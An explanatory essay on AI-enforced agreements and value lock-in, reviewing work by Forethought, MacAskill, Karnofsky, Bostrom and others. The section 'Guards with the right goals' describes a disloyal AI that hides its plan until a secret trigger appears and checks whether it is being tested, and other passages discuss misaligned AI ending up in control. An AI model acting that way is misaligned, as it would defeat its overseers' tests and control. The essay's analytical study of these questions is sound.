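A blind spot in a popular AI mediator could affect millions of disputes, while a human mediator's affects only the few she handles. *Agora* (2026) mentions earlier warnings that using language models to summarise public opinion could concentrate the power to interpret it.

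Competition between suppliers may not solve this. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote without a fresh interview were more similar to one another (average similarity score 0.745) than opinions based on a fresh interview (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without a fresh interview began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747). Only 33 opinions in the comparison were based on a fresh interview, but the results suggest that different models may share many habits.

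*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) warns of a feedback loop between models and their users. A model learns opinions from what people write and repeats them back with apparent authority. People mistake this for independent evidence and become more confident in those opinions, and the model then learns from them again.

In the mathematical version, *n* users and one AI system estimate an unknown number. At each step, everyone makes a new, imprecise measurement. The users report their estimates to the AI, which combines them and announces the result. The users then update their own estimates using that result. The AI counts each user's evidence at a fraction *a* of its claimed strength, and each user counts the AI's at a fraction *b*. Each round trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the apparent strength of old evidence by *n* × *a* × *b*.

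With 100 users and both fractions at 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25, so old evidence fades and new measurements correct the group. With both fractions at 0.2, the multiplier is 4. The earliest measurements seem four times stronger after every round trip, and new ones arrive too slowly to matter. The group becomes more and more confident but cannot converge on the true number. The threshold is a multiplier of 1, which 100 users reach when both fractions are only 0.1.

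This result is less alarming than it sounds, because even a slightly wrong estimate counts as false. The group settles on an average of many people's early measurements, which may be close to the truth if their errors are independent. A bigger worry is that later evidence can hardly move that average. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking could correct people's beliefs, and that people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more of them.

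They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which started with opinions taken from a Reddit forum. Another copy acted as an expert that saw all the opinions and broadcast a summary. On each of four topics, including whether falling populations are good for future generations, the opinions converged near one extreme. The simulation shows how the process could work in language, but the agents had instructions about how much to trust the expert and received no new facts that could contradict it.

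For evidence about people, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages, which fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also checked whether the trend changed abruptly when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which might have learned from more recent users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, switches were associated with less variety on all six measures, though only two of the results were statistically significant.

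These data cannot show that anyone's beliefs became fixed. People may write about fewer ideas because a new version is better at certain tasks, or because they already know what they think. Changes in the news or in who used the site could also coincide with the switch to a new version. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The models are also old now. A randomised experiment would be more convincing, such as one that uses a browser extension to alter the answers some people get.

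These studies therefore partly support the concern about dependence on a single mediator. They provide some evidence that models make similar contributions and may narrow what people discuss, but none shows a group that could no longer change its mind.

### When leaving means leaving alone

The argument that a coordination standard could become hard to leave relies on an analogy with keyboards and railway gauges. The analogy is fairly close, because a matchmaking service is of little use until many people join, as Forethought notes. The arbitrators Forethought proposes would also keep public databases of past rulings, so the busiest arbitrator would be the most predictable and would attract more business as a result.

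Suppose a company has 2,000 contracts that name the same AI arbitrator, and a better arbitrator appears. The company can name the new one in future contracts, but it needs the other party's consent to change each existing contract. Some of those parties may prefer the old arbitrator because its rulings favour them.

Open design could reduce the problem. Habermolt accepts agents that users run elsewhere, through the same interface its own agents use. Forethought points out that a decentralised matchmaking service would be easier to leave. But users gain little from being able to take their data elsewhere if everybody else stays, so they might also need a way to move together.

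### The case for building some of them early

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for speeding up the development of such tools because companies will eventually build the profitable ones, but perhaps months or years later than they could. During rapid AI progress, that delay might determine whether governments can verify an agreement by the time they urgently need to. Supporters can speed up a tool by collecting training data, designing performance tests or making it easier to use. They can often do this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous tool may take broad agreement. Forethought suggests that around 30% of people working on existential risk should concentrate on useful AI applications now.

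The same article warns that commitment tools could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats, or lock in choices before humanity is wise enough to make them well. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), the overview of the series that includes the coordination sketches, therefore pairs coordination with tools for forecasting, checking claims and reflecting on decisions.

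In the coordination sketches, Forethought argues that somebody will almost certainly build this technology, so careful people should start early and influence which versions spread. If the tools are coming anyway, the main benefit of starting early is a better design, which lasts only if later builders keep it. The argument therefore relies partly on path dependence, which would also preserve early mistakes.

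Forethought expects accelerating some versions of these technologies to do more good than harm, and considers transparent facilitation and widely available charter tech hard to misuse. But it is not yet confident which parts of the field are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else. It asks for more work on which versions "(if any) are robustly good".

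## Could agreements enforced by AI last indefinitely?

If AI systems only draft an agreement or check compliance, people still have to enforce it. Those judges, soldiers and officials can take bribes or change their minds, and they eventually retire or die. Honduras's unamendable ban on presidential re-election lasted only until the country's own judges set it aside. If AI systems also did the enforcing, an agreement might stay in force after everyone who wanted it had died.

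Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that agreements enforced by AI could last indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that, with AGI, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that a rich and determined group could do this, but not that anyone is likely to, or that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrives. Their argument has three steps.

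| Step | How it would work | Their confidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve a specification of the values | Store it digitally, in many copies that correct one another | Seems solid | Faults that affect every copy |
| Pursue the values without drifting from them | AI systems that share the values do all the essential work and check one another | Less certain, though more likely than not | Nobody can yet reliably give an AI system chosen goals, and learning might change them |
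| Prevent disruption | Keep backups everywhere and stop anyone from building a rival | Seems solid, for an institution that already dominates the world | Whether any institution would dominate |

They are most confident about the first few million years on Earth, because a society could get through them by stopping all change. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel and some luck with physics. The society might also meet aliens, which they consider the most likely way for such an arrangement to end. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could probably be made stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly justify a probability of at least 20%.

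### Copies that correct one another

Suppose an institution stores its charter on three computers, and each has a 1% chance of corrupting its copy in any year. Once a year, the institution compares the copies and replaces any that doesn't match the others with the majority version. It loses the charter only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to be corrupted, and the probability drops to about 0.001%.

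The regular repairs are essential. If nobody repaired the five copies for a century, each would have a 63% chance of being corrupt, and there would be a 74% chance that most of them were, so five copies would be worse than one. With yearly repairs, the risk of most copies being corrupt at any point in the century is about 0.1%. Five copies would not be enough for a million years, but eleven, also repaired yearly, would reduce the risk over that period to about 0.04%.

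Computers could preserve an institution's files for a billion years if somebody kept replacing the machines. At an error rate reported for ordinary memory, a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of surviving that long unchanged, but five copies compared daily would have about a 99.99% chance of keeping a million gigabytes intact. An institution would need this much protection only for a few crucial files, so the cost would be small.

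These figures assume that the copies fail independently. Keeping them on different continents protects them from an earthquake, but not from a shared design fault or an order to overwrite them all. If something has a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the institution has a 63% chance of losing its charter within a million years, however many copies it keeps. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy everything, but they rely on the institution's power to prevent such events.

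### An old rule in a new world

A perfectly preserved rule can still be unclear. Suppose a treaty bans weapons of mass destruction, and 200 years later somebody invents a machine that controls the weather. Comparing copies of the treaty won't settle whether the machine is a weapon, because they all contain the same sentence. Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data correctly and runs its program as written, but it doesn't prevent changes that come from the program working properly.

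Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore propose storing a mind as well as a text. The mind could be an AI system that knows what the founders meant, or an emulation (a detailed simulation of a particular human brain). When a hard case comes up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind and ask for its judgement.

The fresh copy has to learn what has happened since the founding, and learning might change its values unless the system keeps its goals entirely separate from its knowledge. Humans seem to hold their values as a mix of habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and AI systems may turn out to be similar. The concepts in a goal can also shift. For example, a system that must protect "persons" will eventually have to decide whether a copied mind is one.

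The institution could look for drift by starting many copies of an AI system, giving them the facts in different orders, and seeing whether their verdicts depended on the order. It could also give an uninformed copy a short, accurate summary of what an informed copy wanted to do, and treat a horrified reaction as a warning. For everyday work, it could reset its AI systems often, have fresh copies supervise those that had been running longer, and take majority votes among systems with slightly different experiences.

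Majority votes correct random drift well, for the same reason that they correct random errors in a file. They don't help against an argument that is persuasive but wrong. If an argument has a 60% chance of misleading each copy, a panel of three copies reaches the wrong answer 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so 98% of the time. Adding copies makes the panel more reliable only if each copy is more likely to be right than wrong.

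A very cautious institution could refuse to consider such arguments. It could settle each dilemma with a tolerable option rather than the best one, and use weak AI systems to recognise troublesome ideas and keep them away from the important systems. If that wasn't enough, it could stop all work on philosophy, and then on technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that even an incoherent set of values could survive if nobody was allowed to examine it.

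This is a fair answer to the objection that learning would change an institution's values, but it has a serious drawback. An institution that avoids every argument that might change its mind also avoids the ones that would show it was mistaken. It may also struggle to keep technology while giving up philosophy, because new inventions raise philosophical questions, such as whether copied minds should vote. If some moral views are correct, or thinking leads everyone towards similar views for another reason, institutions that kept thinking might end up with similar values wherever they started, in which case only those that refused to think could preserve very different ones.

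### Guards with the right goals

The alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend, remains unsolved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of it. The AI systems would need only about human ability, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban cheaper but less trustworthy ones. Their values would only need to be close to the founders'. For example, somebody who wanted to preserve a religion might rather entrust it to a slightly inaccurate AI system than to a thousand generations of descendants, each passing it on imperfectly.

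The institution could test a candidate AI system far more thoroughly than anyone can test a civil servant. It could run thousands of copies through simulated crises and temptations, and use tools that read the system's internal computations to check whether it was trying to work out if it was being tested.

But testers can't simulate some situations. Two huge prime numbers are easy to multiply but can be practically impossible to recover from their product. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the factors of one such product, and the testers would never find that input. The institution could closely supervise a system whenever it encountered such an unusual input, or look for the hidden plan in its internal computations. Nobody knows how well either approach would work on future systems.

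Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think people could probably solve this easier problem with enough time and money, though they may not have enough time. If developers deploy AGI widely before anyone solves it, they think AI systems with other goals would probably end up in charge. They leave open whether a world run by such systems would be stable. Alignment failure is therefore a strong objection to the idea that people could choose what to lock in, but a weaker one to the idea that AGI could settle the long-run future.

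The tests also raise an ethical problem. If AI systems can be harmed, repeatedly copying, stress-testing and resetting one might seriously harm it, though an unscrupulous ruler would do it anyway.

### Keeping everyone else out

Governments that hoped to last forever have fallen for reasons that AI might remove. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Leaders also die, and their successors have other ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, which suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Immortal rulers might therefore make less difference than expected, at least while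 others could still overthrow them.

Natural disasters would probably not be a serious threat to an agreement enforced by AI. Ord puts the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would add up to 63% over a million years if it stayed the same. But asteroids and volcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, which AI systems running on nuclear power don't need.

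Rebels would face constant surveillance. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. At that rate, using the same processing power to watch one person continuously would cost between $300 and $15,000 a year after ten more years. The institution could probably manage with much less surveillance, so long as it stopped anyone from building powerful weapons, raising a rival army or leaving for another part of space. The paper's main uncertainty is about hacking, because a centralised system might have a weakness that an attacker could exploit everywhere at once, causing all the backups to fail together.

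The argument so far assumes that one institution already dominates the world, which is hard to defend. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky discusses this assumption as a gap in his own argument that this may be the most important century in history. He lists forces that have stopped emperors from freezing their societies, including death, new generations, natural events and the difficulty of monitoring everybody. He thinks technology could remove all of these, but not competition between societies. However firmly a government controls its own people, another government can still attack it, or threaten to attack it to extract concessions.

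Karnofsky offers three replies. The first society to automate science might make several centuries' worth of progress within months, leaving nobody able to compete with it. The major powers might see this coming and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be so easy to defend that nobody would bother to attack them.

All three replies are possible, but MacAskill doesn't estimate how likely they are. The first depends on extremely fast progress and on rivals failing to copy it. The third is a guess about weapons that don't exist. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them, although he thinks star systems might be defensible for good. Only the second reply relies on coordination. If rivals could make a binding agreement never to attack one another, the agreement would remove the main remaining source of change.

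The future might become fixed even if competition continues. Karnofsky takes a criticism that the economist Robin Hanson made of him on the blog Overcoming Bias to imply a world full of beings that do almost nothing but work, because others would outcompete them if they stopped. This outcome would be predictable, even though no government would have chosen it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson complains that people who worry about values becoming fixed mix up two ways it could happen, through a power that takes over and forbids change or through competition that favours the same values everywhere. A treaty might prevent competition from fixing values, but it could also create a power that forbids change.

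Karnofsky also describes a future that stays unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately protect its diversity. He is "far from confident" in his reasoning about lock-in, and says most of his case for the importance of this century would hold without it. *AGI and Lock-in*, published two years later, gives the detailed account of stability that he lacked. But it mostly assumes an institution has already defeated or absorbed its rivals, so it does little to show that this would happen.

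### Promises between rivals

Rivals sometimes fight even though both would prefer a deal, because neither can trust the other to keep it. The political scientist James Fearon listed this commitment problem in 1995 as one of three reasons rational opponents might go to war.

Suppose two countries dispute a region worth 100. If they went to war today, each would have an even chance of winning all of it and would spend 10 on the fighting, so each could expect 40. An equal split would be better for both. But one country is growing, and in ten years it would have a 90% chance of winning. A war would then be worth 80 to it and nothing to its neighbour, so it could demand at least 80 of the 100. The neighbour can see that if it accepts an equal split today, its share will probably shrink to 20 or less. Unless it earns a great deal from the region in the meantime, it does better to attack now.

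The growing country would be willing to promise never to ask for more than half, since 50 is better than the 40 it can expect from an immediate war. But nobody could enforce that promise once the country was stronger.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman speculate that AI could solve this problem. The two countries could jointly build an AI system whose goal was to preserve the equal split, and give it enough military power to do so. Neither side would need to trust the other's future leaders. Neither could bribe the system to release it from the agreement, the way the seller could bribe the third party in Schelling's house sale, because the system's only goal would be to uphold the agreement.

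The same system could also hold both countries to terms that neither still wants. Suppose the treaty also bans dams on their shared river, and 30 years later the climate has changed and both governments want to build one. If the system's goal is to uphold the original text, it will stop them, and they will have given up the power to overrule it.

They could have avoided this without weakening the promise. The system could enforce the treaty against either one acting alone, but let the two countries change it together. The weaker country would still be safe, because it could refuse to give up its half of the region.

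The founders might still have reasons to leave the clause out. They may worry that a corrupt government will sell its consent, or that the stronger country will obtain it with a trade embargo that the treaty doesn't forbid. With 50 countries instead of two, requiring everyone's consent would also let any one of them hold out and block a change. The treaty could instead let a large majority make changes, but the growing country might then assemble that majority against its neighbour. The founders would still have to choose a rule, though AI would make it much easier to enforce.

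### MacAskill's recipe

MacAskill describes how a permanent constitution might work. In his scenario, a country, company, alliance or world government that dominates the world trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. To make enforcement possible, the dominant power either lets the AGI run the country or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It also stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places. As the working AI systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they are still loyal. MacAskill compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

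Faithful enforcement could also preserve injustice. Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he helped write required the return of those who escaped. A faithful ghost of Madison would have enforced that clause until somebody amended it. But the AGI would also enforce the amendment procedure, so if the constitution let voters rewrite any part of it, the AGI would have to accept the new version. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give "Ensure that future civilisational decisions are made democratically" as one example of a goal that such a system could preserve.

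Perfect enforcement would remove a safeguard that people seldom plan for. When formal revision fails, groups often find a way around the rules, as Polish nobles did with their confederations and Ethereum's users did with the hard fork. Coup plotters and corrupt judges also get around the rules, so preventing this would do some good. But a badly written amendment rule that now causes a country a few difficult decades might become permanent if robots enforced it.

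Two countries could use a similar method for a treaty. They would also have to verify that every military and police AI system in both countries was loyal to the treaty, since either side could otherwise build a secret army. MacAskill thinks such verification would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AGI's weights clearly enough. Inspectors could then check the systems they knew about, but they would still have to find any hidden ones.

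He thinks some treaties of this kind would probably benefit both sides by sparing them war or economic conflict, and that they needn't be permanent. A treaty could expire after 20 years unless both governments renewed it. This would bring back some of the commitment problem, because the growing country could wait for the treaty to expire and then demand more. A longer term would reassure its neighbour, but would also bind both countries to any mistakes in the treaty for longer.

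### Buying time with time

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a group could achieve permanence in stages, first making itself secure for a few decades and then using that time to extend its security. This would let it spread the cost, wait for better technology, and put off deciding exactly which values to preserve.

MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those to secure 40, and so on. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

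Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The table shows the chance of surviving if the first period lasts 10 years and carries a 10% risk, and each later period is twice as long as the one before.

| Risk of failure in each period | After 5 periods (310 years) | After 10 periods (10,230 years) | After 17 periods (1.3 million years) | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
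| Stays at 10% | 59% | 35% | 17% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the period) | 79% | 74% | 70% | 0% |
| Halves each time: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 82% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A constant risk eventually ends any regime. A shrinking risk can too, if the risks still add up without limit, as in the middle row. A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if the total is finite, as in the bottom row, where 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to 20%.

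The table is still rather worrying. A regime can do enormous damage without lasting forever, and even a constant 10% risk per period gives it a 17% chance of surviving for more than a million years. The chance is this high mainly because each period is twice as long as the last, which is the assumption that most needs defending. To keep the risk at 10% per period, the regime has to halve its yearly risk each time the period doubles. In the bottom row, it has to divide its yearly risk by four each time.

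The regime could not do this indefinitely if some danger was beyond its control. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a successful hack that works everywhere at once. This hardly matters in the first decade, but the tenth period lasts 5,120 years, and over that time there is a 40% chance that such a hack ends the regime. Escape velocity therefore depends on steadily reducing every serious risk, including those the regime shares with its copies and those from its rivals.

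MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have achieved something like lock-in. Some of their liberal values have lasted about 250 years, and they might last far longer if the United States led the transition to AGI and built them into AI-enforced institutions. But Americans have abolished slavery and given women the vote, so the founders' values have survived partly because later generations could change them. The example is better evidence that early decisions can have lasting effects than that rulers can keep extending their control.

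The argument also assumes that the leaders will keep wanting power. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a more hopeful version in which they use the time to think. ("Viatopia" is MacAskill's word for a society on course for something close to the best possible outcome.) For instance, the country that leads in AI could invite every other country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI. The delegates might find they need longer, adopt a temporary constitution for one year, and then renegotiate.

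In a comment on MacAskill's post, Jacob Watts objects that the two versions differ because a ruler who wants to keep power has the same reason to extend it every time, while people who are deliberating might change their minds about whether to continue. It is therefore less clear why each period of reflection should lead to a longer one. Watts adds that a series of ever longer constitutions could also lead gradually to lock-in.

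A sunset clause in the temporary constitution would be one sign a delegate at the convention could use to tell the two apart. If the constitution instead stays in force until a majority votes to end it, the people who run it can keep it in place just by preventing that vote.

### Would anybody want it?

Rulers have tried to make their ideas permanent. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and gave his monuments names that described them as lasting forever, but after his death people gradually returned to the old gods and demolished many of the monuments. In England, Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I banned the Mass and executed Catholics. MacAskill takes cases like Elizabeth's and Mary's as evidence that people in power will often try to entrench their views once they can. These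 cases are also evidence that such attempts often fail, although neither queen had loyal robots to enforce her policies.

AI could give even moderate people reasons to want more stability. If it compressed centuries of wars and inventions into a few years, they might need strong institutions to survive. If it also extended their lives, they would have longer to enjoy whatever position they held. And a very rich society could pay for a lot of security without lowering anyone's standard of living.

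AI-enforced agreements need not be permanent, however. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose an institution that its founders could never change. Karnofsky observes that most governments today try to improve people's lives rather than keep things as they are, although he thinks this could change once there is little left to improve.

Both sources argue that reluctance would only delay lock-in, because a society that avoids it this century can still choose it in the next but cannot reverse it afterward. If the chance of entering a permanent state is 0.1% each year, the chance of having entered one is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000.

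But this assumes that the yearly chance of lock-in stays roughly constant. If people get better at preventing it and the chance shrinks fast enough, they might avoid lock-in forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a society in which lock-in had become permanently unlikely would already have stabilised something. For example, it might have a lasting ban on anyone seizing enough power to end elections. Such a ban would still leave later generations free to change almost everything else.

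## Is humanity safer if it can steer its long-term future?

A lasting ban on anyone seizing enough power to end elections would be a modest example of collective steering, because people would have looked far ahead, agreed to rule out one kind of future, and made their decision last. Some writers think humanity will need much more steering of this kind for the future to go well, while others are more afraid of any group that becomes able to steer it.

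### Changes that nobody chose

Humanity has done little steering on this scale so far. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of farming, which plausibly spread because of competition between groups. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they were more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases, so most people would probably have rejected farming if they could have decided jointly, but Stone Age people had no way to do that.

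Assadi calls this sort of outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. It could come about if technology stops advancing and the most competitive practices at that point dominate for good, or if competition changes what the world's inhabitants want. For example, if competition filled the world with the tireless workers that Karnofsky describes, they would choose differently from us even if they later gained control of their future.

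This may seem remote because rich societies can now afford many inefficient customs. Assadi suggests two reasons why that might not last. Growth in income per person must eventually stop if people can get only so much wealth from a fixed stock of resources. And technology now changes too fast for competition to weed out the institutions that suit it badly, but that change may slow.

Three things could restrain competition. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but harmful. Independent states could coordinate well enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each society could ignore its rivals, as some Andaman Islanders could before farming peoples had ships that reached them. Assadi argues that without any of these an evolutionary future is hard to avoid. If it is in fact inevitable without them, then its probability is at least

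P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If each of these is 60%, the product is about 22%. Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future could dismiss the possibility. That is a little too strong, because moderate confidence in each restraint is enough to make the product small. Someone who gives each restraint a 78% chance of appearing when the earlier ones have failed gets a product of about 1%. The formula also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems.

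Coordination between independent parties sometimes works well. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. States with nuclear weapons have a harder task, because they may not be able to trust the tools they use to check on each other. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write warhead-inspection software that appeared to work properly but gave false results. The winning program let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a weapon, so a country could have used it to take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

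### The Choice Transition

*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) describes a longer history that includes the spread of farming. Physics gave rise to life, and biological evolution gave rise to human culture, without any foresight. Humans can plan ahead, but they mostly do it well on small and medium scales, such as for a building or a vaccination campaign. They have also attempted larger projects, such as the American constitution, communism and the United Nations. Some of these had considerable success, but all had important consequences that nobody expected. Markets and arms races also produce results that no one set out to achieve. Markets sustain factory farming, for example, even though many people who buy meat find it repugnant.

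The Choice Transition is a hypothetical shift after which deliberate steering has enough influence to determine which new forces shape the world. It would require a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition that understands how such forces emerge, cares about the distant future, and can coordinate to act on its plans. Nobody comes close to this on a global scale today. AI could improve foresight and coordination, but it could also make steering harder if companies run by AI compete so fiercely that none can pursue anything except growth.

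Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think such a transition will very probably happen at some point and would be unlikely ever to reverse, because whoever was steering could prevent the rise of anything that might displace them. They mean this mainly as a description, since either a democratic world republic or an immortal dictator could end up steering. Steering doesn't require a single decision-maker, and they think a well-informed liberal democracy could do it. They hope a broad coalition will become able to steer before any one actor can seize control.

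They also quote C. S. Lewis, who feared that if one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, "all men who live after it are the patients of that power". This is a serious problem for anyone who wants more steering to protect against lock-in. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D accept that locking in a set of values practically requires a Choice Transition, and that a successful transition would probably lead to such lock-in eventually, though perhaps only after long thought.

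### Problems that may need a single authority

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that some coordination problems may be unsolvable as long as the world has many independent powers at the top. The alternative it describes is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it would control such things as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A singleton could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy does.

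A singleton could stop arms races, prevent a race into space in which settlers use up resources to get ahead of one another, and stop one state from using a technological lead to dispossess everyone else. It could also change the conditions under which people or digital minds compete, so that their evolution does not lead to a terrible outcome. The argument for a singleton assumes that these problems are grave, that treaties between independent powers cannot solve them, and that the singleton would want to solve them.

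Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) adds a more urgent reason for strong global governance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been useful or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, and one person in ten million wanted to use one. In a world of eight billion, that is 800 people, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom argues that a civilisation in this position would need extremely effective policing everywhere, and global governance to ensure that no country opted out.

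No one knows whether the urn contains a black ball, and some dangerous inventions might be manageable without mass surveillance. Commenters on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the hypothesis, mention very good vaccines and protective equipment as alternatives for biological weapons. One also objects that critics treat Bostrom as recommending global surveillance when he only analyses it. Building it would be dangerous in either case. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours warns that global institutions for monitoring and enforcement could centralise power and then be captured by a totalitarian group, though it does not think such outcomes particularly likely.

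### A world with no neighbours

Bostrom himself explains that a bad singleton would lack the outside influences that can help a badly run country. If one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, others overtake it. They may invade, some of its people may leave, and foreign inventions eventually reach those who stay. Its citizens can also see from their neighbours that life could be different. None of this can help if the whole world has one government. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a range of societies within it, but a bad one would have no reason to.

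Emigration matters even in a democracy. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. It also predicts that voters would know even less about a world government's policies than they do about their own country's.

Bryan Caplan thinks outside pressure is also one reason why changes of leader have weakened totalitarian regimes. In a 2005 summary of his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" on the blog Econlib, he argues that such a regime needs successors who believe in it. But to keep up with freer rivals, it has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas, which weaken their belief. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate without falling behind. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan writes that "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow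 than avoiding only those changes that threaten the regime.

Caplan therefore fears both technology that solves the succession problem and any movement towards world government. In a passage reproduced on Econlib in 2008, he gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. This is openly a guess, with only a few regimes to learn from, all of which had neighbours. North Korea complicates the argument, because it has passed power from father to son twice despite having a much richer and freer country next door. It managed this partly by isolating its people and accepting poverty, and a world regime would risk less by doing the same, since no rival could take advantage of its weakness.

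One reader of Caplan's summary replied that a world government would also deprive a would-be dictator of his best excuse, a foreign enemy. This is a fair point, but rulers can invent internal enemies too. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual ways totalitarian states have fallen. A world government would directly eliminate only foreign wars. Whether resistance or a failed succession could still bring down a totalitarian regime would depend on technology and on how many people the rulers needed.

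### Decay, or competence in a bad cause

Robin Hanson has a different worry, that a world government would rot. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, he notes that large software systems become harder to change as their parts come to depend on one another, until somebody discards them and starts again. Legal systems become tangled in the same way, though rulers such as Justinian have occasionally simplified them. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating much more than those with only a few. He asks whether a world government would be more like a competitive industry or an ageing firm, and whether keeping it simple would be enough to stop it rotting.

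Hanson offers these analogies as reasons to investigate. He later added a reference to a 2023 study in which Marten Scheffer and colleagues used the methods doctors use to study survival to analyze several hundred premodern states. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. But these states had rivals, so the study can't show whether an old state without any would collapse or just govern badly for a very long time.

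If world governments eventually collapse, the outcome Caplan fears would end, but so would the protection Bostrom wants. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable, and competition could resume afterwards.

Hanson has also come to worry about a world government that works well. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, he says present forms of government are probably too incompetent to manage the whole world for long. That might change with futarchy, his own proposal, in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. If voters told a world futarchy to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents happy, it might skilfully prevent any rival from emerging while the population shrank, in comfort, towards extinction.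 The argument requires only a very effective government, a goal that leaves out something important, and nobody outside pursuing a different one, so it applies even without decay or tyranny.

### Putting off the decision

One possible answer to Hanson is for humanity to gain the power to steer its future but wait before choosing a direction. The best-known proposal is the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which describes it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. Humanity would first reduce extinction risk to an acceptable level, then put off irreversible projects, such as settling other star systems, until it had thought them through. Ord suggests the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once mentioned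 a million years.

The case for waiting is that a mistake about values could affect the whole future, while a delay of a few centuries would be short in comparison. This assumes that society can stay safe while it waits, that its thinking will improve its values, and that it will be able to end the wait once it has finished thinking.

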